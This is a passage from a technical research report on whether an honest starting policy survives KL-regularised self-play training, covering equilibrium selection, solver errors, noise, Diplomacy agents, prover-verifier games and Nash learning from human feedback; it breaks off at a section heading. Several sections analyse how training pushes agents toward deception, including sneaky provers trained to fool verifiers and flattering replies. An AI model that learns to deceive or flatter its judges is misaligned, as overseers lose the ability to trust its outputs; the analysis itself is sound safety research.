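### A request for 0.32 that ended at 0.186

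The clearest failure in the September study occurred in the game with the inspection family, (p, 2p, 1 − 3p). When Leal requested p = 0.32, the chain ended near 0.186, and a request for 0.28 ended near 0.196. Both results were equilibria, with exploitability below 0.00000001. If the third action were the honest report, as in the inspection game, the first chain would have started with 4% honest play and ended with 44%, so the error would have favoured honesty, though only by accident.

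In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove that the solution of an exact round diverges from its reference by at most the reference's exploitability divided by η. This bound is zero for an equilibrium, so an exact round cannot move away from an equilibrium reference. The final policy's divergence from the requested one is about 0.76. At Leal's η of 0.5, one exact round could produce that divergence only if its reference had an exploitability of at least 0.38.

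The solver departs from exact rounds in several ways. The policy starts away from the reference, a round may end before it is solved, Leal reports the least exploitable of about 60 snapshots instead of the last one, and the Adam fit is approximate. A quantity from the inspection game can rule out most of these. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the three probabilities in the order above, the payoffs never change

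x₁x₂²/x₃³.

The quantity equals 1 for the uniform policy and 2,048 for the requested equilibrium. Before the fit, each step of Leal's update takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the current policy and the reference, then adds payoffs. The quantity must therefore stay between its values for the initial policy and the first reference, no matter how early a round ends or how often the reference changes. Leal starts policies near uniform, so p should end between about 0.218 and 0.32.

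At p = 0.186 the quantity is 0.30, well below 1. The separate starting point and unfinished rounds could have pulled the result down towards 0.218, but not below it. The choice of snapshot could not have taken it below 0.218 either, since every snapshot obeys the same limits. If the code follows the published update, the only remaining explanation is the fit. In this game the fit consists of four Adam steps per update, and Adam rescales the change in each parameter separately, so the fitted policy need not stay within those limits.

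Running the same update without the fit would test this explanation. Starting the policy at the reference would also test it, because the first target would then equal the current policy and the fit would have nothing to correct. Leal ran the control with separate starting points only in Kuhn poker, where this failure did not occur.

The problem also appeared in the game with a two-parameter family, which contains the same skewed pair of actions. The average error was 0.0012 for 15 of its 21 targets and 0.139 for the six near one edge of the family. Leal describes the affected targets as lying near the boundary of a family with a sharply curved entropy peak, but this description does not explain how the solver produces the errors.

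### Scatter that exploitability does not reveal

A different failure occurred in matching pennies with an added safe action. With a learning step of 1.0, runs from a uniform first reference reached different equilibria depending on the random seed. Across seeds, the probability of the safe action had a standard deviation of about 0.10 around a target of 1/3. The median exploitability was only 0.0007, so each run looked successful when viewed alone. The problem went unnoticed in an earlier version of the study because a single run happened to land near the right equilibrium.

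With a step of 0.25, the scatter fell below 0.001. The approximate fit is again a plausible cause, since it has less to correct each time when the steps are smaller. Leal chose the step for each game using only uniform starts, before checking how well the other targets worked, which guards against tuning the solver to produce the desired result.

Random errors of this size could hide the effect of an honest start or be mistaken for it. An experiment on honesty would therefore need many seeds for each starting reference.

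### When only one player learns

In Leal's experiments, an equilibrium start stays in place because both players learn. Kubicek and colleagues instead had one player keep learning against a frozen opponent. They used rock-paper-scissors and a lopsided version of matching pennies, and started from policies with an exploitability below 0.02. The learner stayed near its start when the reference was fixed, but when the reference moved, the learner gradually became a best response to the frozen opponent, and a new opponent could exploit it.

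The cause is a small imbalance in the frozen opponent. If it plays paper slightly too often, scissors has a slightly higher payoff, and each replacement of the reference shifts play further toward scissors. With η = 0.2, a payoff difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds between two actions by e^5, or about 148, over 100 rounds. Honest play would fade from an honest starting reference in the same way if Bob's policy stayed frozen at a point where lying had a slightly higher payoff.

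## What happens when honest play loses, or when the game is not zero-sum?

The frozen opponent is one case of a wider problem. In the debate table and the inspection game, an honest start had a lasting effect because honest play did as well as the best dishonest play. If honest play had done even slightly worse, it would eventually have disappeared. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the start can matter much more, and may determine whether play ends up completely honest or completely dishonest.

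### Honest play that earns slightly less

Suppose Alice's rewards are fixed and deception earns her g more than honesty, so that the odds of honesty shrink by the familiar factor exp(−g/η) each round. If they start at R to 1, they reach parity after

K = η log(R)/g

rounds. With starting odds of 99 to 1, η = 1 and a gap of 0.1, this is 4.6/0.1, or about 46 rounds. With a gap of 0.001 it is about 4,600. The table gives Alice's probability of honesty in both cases.

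| Rounds | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 46 | 49.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| 4,600 | 0.0% | 49.9% |

A fixed reference prevents this. With a gap of 0.1, the odds settle at 99·exp(−0.1), or about 90 to 1, and stay there however long training runs, but Alice gives up nearly the whole 0.1 in every game.

If the designer keeps replacing the reference, a more honest start delays the shift to deception only slightly, because K grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. At the larger gap, play that starts with odds of a million to one in favor of honesty would reach parity after 138 rounds. The payoff matters far more than the start. If the payoff for honesty were 0.1 higher than for deception, even play that starts with odds of 1 to 99 would reach parity after 46 rounds and then become almost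 completely honest.

When Bob learns too, the convergence proof's bound on bad actions gives a similar limit. Suppose a zero-sum matrix game has an equilibrium in which Alice always deceives and Bob always plays one action, and that honesty would earn Alice 0.1 less against that action. Suppose also that Alice starts with a 1% probability of deceiving and Bob with a 50% probability of playing his equilibrium action. The divergence is then log 100 + log 2 ≈ 5.3, so with η = 1 Alice plays honestly for the equivalent of at most 53 rounds over the whole chain.

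The bias in the debate table is therefore fragile. Suppose elaborate arguments sway the judge slightly, so that the obfuscated lie earns 0.001 against a challenge instead of 0. With the honest start and Bob initially challenging half the time, honesty would still fall to about 59% in the early rounds, but it would then keep falling. Obfuscation would catch up after roughly 360 more rounds and then take over. If Bob initially challenged 99% of the time, catching up would take about 2,700 rounds.

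A slow loss and a lasting bias can look alike for a long time. In a slow loss, the log odds keep falling by g/η per round, while with a lasting bias the changes shrink and have a finite sum. Measuring a small gap directly takes many debates. If each debate scores 1 or −1 with about equal chance, a gap of 0.001 equals two standard errors only after about 8 million debates of each kind.

Designers who plan a limited number of rounds can work with a weaker guarantee. Over 200 rounds with η = 1, honest play that starts with 99-to-1 odds keeps its majority as long as the gap stays below 4.6/200, or 0.023.

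### Why the KL inequality fails outside zero-sum games

The inequality that kept the chain from moving away from any equilibrium depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. Without that assumption, the steps of the proof give

KL(z*, z) = KL(z*, z′) + KL(z′, z) + (G_A + G_B)/η.

Here G_A is what Alice would gain by switching from her new policy to her part of z* while Bob keeps his new policy, and G_B is the same for Bob. In a zero-sum game, G_A + G_B is the shortfall, which is never negative. In other games both gains can be negative, because a player may do worse by switching to an equilibrium alone. The chain can then move away from the equilibrium.

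Suppose Alice and Bob write separate reports on the same incident. Each scores 1 if both are honest, 2 if both tell the same false story, and 0 if the reports conflict. Always being honest is an equilibrium, since a player who lies alone scores 0. Always telling the same false story is also an equilibrium, and both players score higher in it.

Let both start with the same probability of honesty, p. Against a partner who is honest with probability p′, honesty earns p′ and lying earns 2(1 − p′). A round therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by

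exp((3p′ − 2)/η).

The exponent is zero at p′ = 2/3, which is the game's third equilibrium. Honesty grows above that value and shrinks below it. Solving the rounds numerically with η = 1 gives these chains.

| Round | Honest, from 70% | Honest, from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.4% |
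| Limit | 100% | 0% |

In the second chain, the divergence of the honest equilibrium from the reference rises from 0.86 to 0.98 in the first round, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. A chain that starts at exactly 2/3 stays there, but small deviations from 2/3 roughly triple each round.

Depending on the start, honesty here either takes over completely or disappears, whereas in the inspection game the honest start kept its share close to the original 80%. Keeping the first reference throughout would avoid both extremes, holding honesty at 74.9% in the first chain and 61.1% in the second.

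The threshold rises with the reward for lying together. If that reward is b, both players must start above b/(1 + b) for honest play to survive, provided that η is large enough for each round to have a single solution. A start at 99% therefore survives any b below 99. Honest play can withstand a very large reward for joint lying if neither player can gain by lying alone, but a gain of 0.1 that one player can get alone wears away the same start in 46 rounds.

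### Basins and the tracing procedure

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process reaches it. When Alice and Bob start differently, the basin depends on both references, and one very honest player can lead the other to become honest too. In numerical solutions with η = 1, if Alice starts 90% honest, Bob needs to start only about 35% honest for both to end fully honest.

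Game theorists have long studied how a starting point can select an equilibrium. The best-known method is John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, which begins with a prior, a shared guess about how each player will behave. At first the players respond only to the prior. The procedure then gradually shifts weight from the prior to the players' actual strategies, tracking the equilibrium as it changes.

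In the reporting game with equal priors, the tracing procedure has the same threshold as the KL chain. Honesty is the best response to the prior if p exceeds 2/3, and it only becomes more attractive as the players' actual honesty gains weight. With unequal priors, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the prior makes Alice 90% honest and Bob 50% honest. Bob starts out honest and Alice starts out lying, and the outcome depends on who switches first. Bob switches to lying when the players' actual behaviour reaches a weight of 0.26, and Alice would have switched to honesty at 0.33, so both players end up lying, whereas the KL chain from the same start ends in honesty.

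| Alice's starting honesty | Bob's minimum for the KL chain | Bob's minimum for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | about 35% | 55% |
| 99% | about 10% | 50.5% |

Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, calls the set of priors that lead to an equilibrium its source set. Every Nash equilibrium has a nonempty source set, but the set need not be convex, so a blend of two priors that lead to one equilibrium can lead to another. The KL chain's basins can also be non-convex, so a designer who blends two references that each lead to honesty may get one that leads to dishonesty. With η = 1, the chain ends in full honesty if one player starts at 99% honesty and the other at 20%, whichever player starts higher. Averaging those two starts puts both players at 59.5%, and from there the chain ends in full dishonesty.

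Another method traces quantal response equilibria, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In the standard version, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where λ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. This is one round of the KL chain from a uniform reference, with λ = 1/η. Raising λ from zero therefore lowers the penalty weight η while the uniform reference stays fixed.

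*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) illustrates the resulting path with a game that pays 1.80 dollars for one kind of coordination and 0.90 for the other, the same ratio as in the reporting game, but adds an outside option. The path starts at the centre of the strategy space and ends at the higher-paying equilibrium. In *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences*, Theodore Turocy compares such paths to the tracing procedure and gives a condition under which they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. In the reporting game the products are 4 for lying and 1 for honesty, and the path from the uniform start ends in lying.

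Under some penalties, a uniform start can lead to an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, use a penalty that amounts to the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. They prove that with two players, the path from the uniform profile reaches the outcome with the largest sum of the square roots of the players' payoffs. Suppose Alice gets 9 and Bob gets 1 from honesty, while each gets 3.5 from lying. The sums are 4 for honesty and 3.74 for lying, so the path ends in honesty even though lying is risk-dominant. The rule covers only uniform starts, and it can fail with three or more players.

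### When a round has several solutions

In a two-player zero-sum game, each penalised round has one solution, but in the reporting game this is guaranteed only when η is above 3/4. Above that value, each player's probability of honesty responds to the other's with a slope below one, so the two response curves can cross only once.

With η = 0.5 and both references at 70% honesty, a round has three solutions, at which the players are honest with probability 90.9%, 57.8% or 5.7%. Learners that adjust gradually from the reference climb to 90.9%. If they begin the round at the uniform policy, they fall to 5.7%. The initial policy and the reference can therefore both affect the outcome, unlike in Leal's control experiment in Kuhn poker, where training followed the reference. A designer who wants an honest start to affect the outcome of such a game should make both the initial policy and the reference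 honest.

A game can have several quantal response equilibria at the same noise level. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) describes two-by-two games with three. Harris, McCallum and Harré find branching even in games with only one Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma (*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*).

Some coordination games avoid the problem. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, study games whose penalised version has a strictly concave potential, a single function whose maximum is an equilibrium. This potential has only one maximum, so their learning method reaches the same equilibrium from any start. The reporting game also has a potential, but that potential has several peaks at low penalty weights.

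### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The best evidence from a large game comes from Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. The players' scores add up to a constant, but any two can gain together at the expense of the rest, so the two-player guarantees do not apply. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they coordinate only through their moves. When one player's unit supports another's attack, the two orders must match exactly, which makes many conventions self-enforcing. Experiments with this version test whether the effect of starting from human play lasts, but they do not measure honesty.

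In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA with no human data. They repeated the training with a different random seed, then had one copy of each agent play six copies of the other. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%, compared with the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong. The two agents had apparently learned incompatible ways of playing.

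The researchers also started training from networks that imitate human games. In one version, self-play kept updating the network that proposes moves. In another, they used a frozen, human-imitating version of that network during training games. The table gives each agent's score against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data.

| Training updates | Proposals updated | Proposals frozen |
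|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | not reported | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% |

DORA scored 11.0% in the same test after 600,000 updates. The human start therefore still gave an advantage after long training, but a shrinking one. Sampling error could readily explain the fall in the middle column, but not the fall in the last column. Freezing the proposals helped, although the agent's estimates of who was winning could still drift away from human play.

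None of these agents had a KL penalty, so the human-like policy was only a starting point. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) added a KL penalty toward a human-imitation reference policy that stayed fixed throughout training. It built on *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021), which found that search with such a penalty plays much better than an imitation policy and predicts human moves equally well.

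The 2022 study tracked how often each agent's most probable move matched the move a human made. Agents without the penalty drifted away from human play during training, whether they started from human data or from scratch. Diplodocus-High, the agent with the stronger penalty, kept matching human moves at a high rate while its score improved. Against a mixed population of agents it scored 28%, compared with 15% for the agent that started from human data but had no penalty, and 13% for DORA. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, it ranked first among players with at least five games.

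Keeping a human reference throughout training thus preserved conventions that starting from human play alone did not. The drift away from human play could have two causes, which the experiments do not separate. Some human habits are mistakes, and training should remove them just as it removes honest play that loses. Others are conventions that would be stable if everyone followed them, but noisy updates may push play out of their basin of attraction.

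In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model towards a policy that combines estimated payoffs with a penalty for departing from a fixed, human-like reference. For two-player zero-sum games, they also bound how much the penalty leaves either player able to gain by deviating. On average over training, this gain is at most the penalty weight times log(1/τ), where τ is the reference's smallest probability. With a weight of 0.01 and a smallest probability of 1%, the bound is 0.046. The training data all come from one reference, an agent called DipNet, so we can't tell from them how a different reference would have changed the model's play.

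Conventions can also be a problem in themselves. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), agents that score well together in the cooperative card game Hanabi fail with partners from separate training runs. One remedy, off-belief learning, first trains agents to read earlier moves only for their literal content. This removes the agents' private conventions instead of trying to start from good ones.

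### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game more closely related to debate. A powerful prover sends a message to a weaker verifier, which must answer a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes. Their incentives agree when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the game is not zero-sum.

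The game has a useful equilibrium, in which the prover sends checkable proofs and the verifier accepts only those. But when both players choose their strategies at the same time, it can also have an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message. The prover then has no reason to send a proof, and the verifier loses nothing by ignoring messages that contain no information. As in the reporting game, neither player can reach the better equilibrium by changing strategy alone, so an honest and informative start might determine which equilibrium they reach.

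Anil and colleagues prove that the starting policy does not affect the result of training in one simple game between a prover and a verifier, as long as it gives every permitted message some probability. The prover sees a bit, and one message is available only when the bit is 1. Gradient descent leads the prover to send that message whenever it can, and the verifier to answer yes only when it receives it. Because the prover cannot fake the message, the verifier can trust it even if it is rare, and this trust rewards the prover for sending it more often. If the prover instead has to commit to its strategy first, training from any such start ends with uninformative messages, so the order of moves determines the result in this game.

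In the same study, verifiers trained only with honest, fully cooperative provers accepted false proofs once the researchers froze the verifiers and trained a prover to deceive them. Their precision, the share of yes answers that were correct, was 0. Verifiers from the adversarial game had a precision of 1.0 in the same test.

Letting the verifier commit first removes the equilibria in which it ignores the prover. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves this for a version with a helpful prover and a sneaky one. In every equilibrium, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones. The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, which language model training only approximates.

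*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains a language model to translate another model's solutions to mathematics problems into a form that a verifier can check. In a faithful role, the translator must keep the original answer, and in a sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong one. On test problems, the faithful translations kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Every round restarts the translator and the verifier from their base models, so the translator's starting policy never changes. The verifier's training data do carry over, mixing translations from all earlier rounds and giving each round twice the weight of the one before.

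These experiments compare training methods and do not vary how honest the translator is at the start. With a small change to the procedure, one chain could start with a translator fine-tuned to give faithful proofs and another with one fine-tuned to give persuasive false proofs, with each round's result becoming the next reference. Training a new sneaky translator against each chain's final verifier would then show whether the honest start produced a verifier that is harder to fool.

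## Do noise and unfinished rounds erase the memory of the start?

A chain of language models would learn from sampled games and end each round after a set number of steps, so it would never solve a round exactly. The resulting errors matter most among tied strategies, where later rounds do not correct them. Random errors gradually increase the differences between runs until they hide the effect of an honest start, while small errors that always favour lying remove the effect completely.

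### Why errors among tied equilibria add up

When a reference lies outside the Nash set, the payoffs move the next reference towards the set. If the reference is already an equilibrium, an exact round leaves it unchanged. So if an error moves Alice from 90% to 89% honest and both are equilibria, the next round keeps the 89%. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) replaces the periodic reference with a running average of the learner's own policies, and proves that this average also exerts no pull at any equilibrium, so it would not undo the error either.

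The standard result on such errors comes from Rockafellar's *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm* (1976), which studied a chain whose penalty is the squared distance from the last reference. A round's error is the distance between its result and its exact solution. If the errors of all rounds have a finite sum, the chain still converges to a single solution, even when many solutions exist.

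The theorem does not identify that solution, but another fact in the same paper bounds its distance from the limit that exact rounds would reach. An exact round never moves two starting points further apart, so each error shifts the limit by at most its own size. Errors of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on therefore shift it by at most 0.2 in total. Even when the errors have a finite sum, it can be large enough to cancel the effect of an honest start.

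Errors that only shrink to zero guarantee even less. Rockafellar gives a counterexample in which the chain moves among tied solutions forever, because its steps shrink but their sum is infinite.

In the KL chain, the log odds between two actions with identical payoffs behave the same way, since an exact round leaves them unchanged. Suppose honesty starts at odds of 9 to 1, or log odds of 2.20, and the error in round k shifts the log odds by 0.1/√k towards lying. The odds become even after about 137 rounds. If the errors have the same typical size but random, independent signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum after 137 rounds has a standard deviation of only 0.23.

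### A random walk in the odds

Now suppose the noise does not shrink. Honesty and lying tie, the odds start at 9 to 1, and each round adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 to the log odds. Variances add, so after K rounds the accumulated noise has standard deviation 0.1√K. It equals the starting bias when

K = (2.197/0.1)² ≈ 480.

The table assumes normally distributed noise. The range covers the middle two thirds of runs, approximately.

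| Rounds | Standard deviation of log odds | Range of honesty | Chance that honesty is below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 77% to 96% | 1.4% |
| 480 | 2.2 | 50% to 99% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 9% to 99.9% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | below 0.1% to above 99.9% | 41% |

The average log odds stay at 2.20 throughout, so the start still has an effect, but that effect becomes harder to detect in a single run as the rounds go on. After 10,000 rounds, an experimenter comparing starts of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 would need about 42 seeds per start for the expected difference in log odds to reach two standard errors. Results can vary across seeds even when the solver has exact payoffs, as Leal found in matching pennies with a safe action.

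The tied strategies need not be duplicates. In the inspection game, exact rounds preserve x₁x₂²/x₃³. If each round adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the logarithm of each probability, the logarithm of this quantity gains noise with standard deviation 0.1√(1 + 4 + 9) ≈ 0.37 per round. After about 280 rounds, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is as large as the difference in this logarithm between the 80% honest start and the uniform one.

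A fixed reference prevents this build-up. If every round returns to the 9-to-1 reference and has an error of 0.1, honesty is between about 89% and 91% in two thirds of rounds, however many rounds there are.

The form of the noise also matters. Suppose the designer makes each new reference by training a copy to imitate 1,000 answers sampled from the last policy. At 90% honesty, the sampling error in the log odds is about 0.105, nearly the same as in the table. But this noise leaves the *probability* of honesty, rather than the log odds, unchanged on average.

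If the copy reproduces the sampled shares exactly, one kind of answer eventually disappears from the sample, after about 650 rounds on average, and cannot return. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. The chance of ending fully honest equals the starting share of honesty, 90%, so the start permanently affects the odds, although one run in ten ends fully dishonest.

### Longer rounds and slower references

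Longer rounds can average out noise before it enters the next reference. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) proves a convergence rate for noisy feedback with a squared-distance penalty. In a run of T steps, each round lasts about T^(4/5) steps, so the reference is replaced only about T^(1/5) times. Ignoring constants, a run of 100,000 steps has ten rounds of 10,000 steps. The learning rate shrinks within each round, and expected exploitability is at most of order log T/T^(1/10).

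Their theorem is about exploitability, but their proof also constrains which equilibrium the chain approaches. They show that the expected squared error of a round of L steps is at most of order log L/L. By Rockafellar's argument, we can add up the errors of all T^(1/5) rounds, and their total is of order √(log T)/T^(1/5), which goes to zero as T grows. A long enough run therefore ends close to where the exact chain would be after the same number of rounds, so noise hardly changes how much the endpoint depends on the starting reference.

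Longer rounds reduce the noise but require many more steps. If the noise in the 9-to-1 example falls with the square root of the round's length, making rounds four times as long halves the noise to 0.05. The starting bias then lasts about 1,930 rounds instead of 480, but the whole run takes sixteen times as many steps. Long rounds can also make training fail. In Savcı's tests with neural networks, 10 of 40 runs collapsed into exploitable play when each reference was held for 200 steps. No run collapsed with a moving average that had the same average lag.

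A faster method keeps a weak pull towards the first reference. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) gives the first reference a weight of 1/(k + 1) in round k and the latest reference the remaining weight. With noisy feedback, the bound on exploitability improves to order log T/T^(1/7), with rounds of about T^(6/7) steps.

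This pull fades too quickly to stop the build-up of noise among ties. Apply the same weights to the log odds, and let d_k be their distance from the start. Then

d_{k+1} = (k/(k + 1)) d_k + noise.

Multiplying by k + 1 and adding up the rounds gives a standard deviation of about 0.1√(K/3) after K rounds. The starting bias lasts three times as long, about 1,450 rounds, but the noise still grows without limit.

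A running average can do better, depending on how it is computed. Savcı uses two kinds. The matrix-game version averages all past policies equally, so the newest one has a weight of only about 1/t at step t and late errors barely move the reference. If we apply this rule to the log odds, with a 2% pull towards the average and noise of 0.1 at every step, the average settles with a standard deviation of about 0.6 around its starting value of 2.20. The neural-network version always gives the newest policy the same weight. With a weight of 1% and the same pull, noise accumulates a third as fast as with no pull and matches the starting bias after about 4,300 steps.

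Other recent convergence results under noise do not establish which of several tied solutions a method reaches. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) covers players who see only their opponent's action and the noisy payoff of their own. The learner achieves the best possible rate, t^(−1/2) after t plays, but this rate is for the duality gap, another name for exploitability. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026), such guarantees remain less understood for methods that pull towards an anchor, especially when the strategies are constrained, as probabilities are.

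*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest result for language models. Its method penalises distance from two policies, the previous round's result and an unchanging base model. The paper proves that the policy converges with high probability despite noisy preferences and unfinished rounds. Because the base-model penalty never goes away, the game has a single solution, so there are no tied solutions among which errors could accumulate. *Strong convergence of a proximal point algorithm with bounded error sequence* (2013) proves a related result for squared distances. With a suitable pull towards an unchanging point, the iterates converge to the solution closest to that point, even if the errors never shrink.

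### Rounds that stop early

An unfinished round can lose the start in a more direct way if the policy and the reference begin at different places. In magnetic mirror descent, the learning rule that Yu and colleagues use within each round, a step with the KL penalty works out as

log π_new = c log π + (1 − c)(log ρ + payoff/η) + constant.

Here π is the current policy, ρ is the reference, and c = 1/(1 + sη) for a learning step of size s. Each step gives the old log policy weight c, so after T steps the initial policy has weight c^T and the first reference has weight 1 − c^T.

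Suppose the reference favors honesty by 9 to 1, the initial policy is uniform, and honesty and lying tie. With c = 2/3, the first replacement has the following honesty.

| Steps in the first round | Weight of the initial policy | Honesty of the new reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 89.7% |
| 60 | about 0 | 90.0% |

This loss happens only in the first round, because the policy begins every later round at the reference and so has the same honest odds. Ten steps are enough in the table, but they would not be with a slower learner. With c = 0.999, the initial policy keeps 99% of the weight after ten steps, and the new reference is only 50.5% honest. Bringing that weight below 1% takes about 4,600 steps. Designers can avoid the problem by starting both the policy and the reference from the same honest model.

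Lu and colleagues describe a continuous-time version of this fading. In DRDA, a policy's score from the start of a round decays as e^(−t), so stopping at t = 4 would leave 1.8% of it. In their theory, each round runs until the policy stops changing, by which point none of that starting score remains.

Unfinished rounds also change where the chain ends when the opponent is still learning. In the two-by-two checking game, Alice and Bob again start at 50:50, with η = 1/3 and c = 2/3, and every round begins at its reference. Both update at the same time, so each responds to what the other did one step earlier. The chain ends at 67.6% deception with one step per round, 55.8% with five, 51.5% with ten, and 50.8% with fully solved rounds.

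The difference arises because in a one-step round Alice responds to the old Bob, who skips half of his checks, instead of the corrected one. The resulting 67.6% exceeds this game's 61.4% limit on deception, which applies only to exact rounds. Cutting rounds short can therefore make the chain less honest even when the payoffs contain no noise.

### Mistakes that never stop

Economists have shown that rare mistakes can make the long-run outcome of a game independent of where play began. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) model a finite population in which successful strategies spread while players occasionally switch at random. They use the term "long-run equilibria" for the few equilibria that survive. That year, Peyton Young gave a general method for finding such equilibria, which he called "stochastically stable".

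In the reporting game from the previous section, suppose ten players each choose between the truth and a common false story, and each responds to the shares in the last round. Honesty is the better choice only if more than two thirds are honest. If everyone is honest, four simultaneous slips are enough to make the group switch to lying, while switching back from full lying takes seven. If each player slips independently 1% of the time, an honest group switches to lying about once in 500,000 rounds, and a lying group switches back about once in 860 billion. Over an endless run, the players therefore lie almost all the time, whatever they did first.

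This prediction depends on how the mistakes occur. If liars slipped about 8% of the time while honest players slipped 1% of the time, the two conventions would be about equally common. The waiting time also grows rapidly with the population. With a hundred players, honesty would collapse only if 34 of them slipped at once, which would practically never happen at a 1% slip rate.

Some of this carries over to policy training, because training has persistent noise and games like this one have a threshold that noise can push a policy across. A single network may cross that threshold more easily than a population would, since one bad update can change the network's behaviour in many situations at once.

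The assumption of a fixed mistake rate is harder to carry over. In the KL chain with η = 1, each round near full honesty raises the log odds of honesty by about 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is too small to offset this, so the log odds keep moving away from the threshold and the honest start permanently decides the outcome. Training runs also end, often with a shrinking learning rate, whereas the economists' result is about what happens over unlimited time.

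Designers can restore the missing assumption by accident, for example by mixing 1% of the uniform policy into every new reference to keep learners exploring. When honesty and lying tie, this mixing halves the distance between Alice's honesty and 50% every 69 rounds. If she starts 90% honest, she is about 55% honest after 200 rounds and 50.3% honest after 500. The mixing erases the start without any randomness, and much faster than the random walk does.

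In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1996) study such small, systematic perturbations, which they call drift. They focus on connected sets of equilibria that prescribe the same behaviour in actual play but differ in what players would do in situations that never arise. The stability of such a set often depends on the drift, and they give a condition under which drift creates strongly stable resting points near the set.

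In the checking game, Alice's tied equilibria differ in what she tells Bob, but drift matters for a similar reason. Suppose Bob never learns to check more than 99.5% of the time. Deception then earns 0.005 more than honesty in every round. With η = 1, if the odds of honesty start at 9 to 1, they fall to even after about 440 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds Alice is about 6% honest. If Bob's remaining mistake were instead a groundless objection, which Alice refutes better when she is honest, the same error rate would raise the odds of honesty from 1 to 9 to even in about 440 rounds.

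## Can language-model training keep an honest start in force?

A penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far noise and small persistent mistakes can move the model from its honest start, but it also prevents training from reaching an exact equilibrium. Some researchers who train language models by self-play replace the reference, as R-NaD does, while others keep the original model in the objective permanently.

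### Two copies and a judge

This line of work is called Nash learning from human feedback, after a 2023 paper by Rémi Munos and colleagues. Two copies of a model each write a reply to the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or a model trained on people's choices, picks the better one. A copy's payoff is its chance of winning minus one half, so the game is zero-sum, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

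The more common approach gives each reply a single score, but scores can't represent circular preferences. In Liu and colleagues' example of how best to spend a Sunday, some users prefer outdoor activities to a book, others prefer a book to television, and a third group prefers television to outdoor activities.

An honest reply and a flattering one tie in this game if they do equally well against every reply that some equilibrium uses. Each copy writes its whole reply without seeing the other's, so the results for matrix games apply, with replies as the actions. Poor replies can still change the ratio of honest to flattering replies before they disappear. Suppose honesty and flattery tie with each other, but flattery beats a garbled reply 90% of the time and honesty beats it only 70% of the time. Both copies start with 80% honest, 10% flattering and 10% garbled replies. The equilibrium closest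 to this start is 88.9% honest. If the reference is replaced each round and the penalty weight grows without bound, the limit is 87.9% honest. The difference is small because garbled replies usually lose to both of the others and soon disappear.

### Methods that replace the reference

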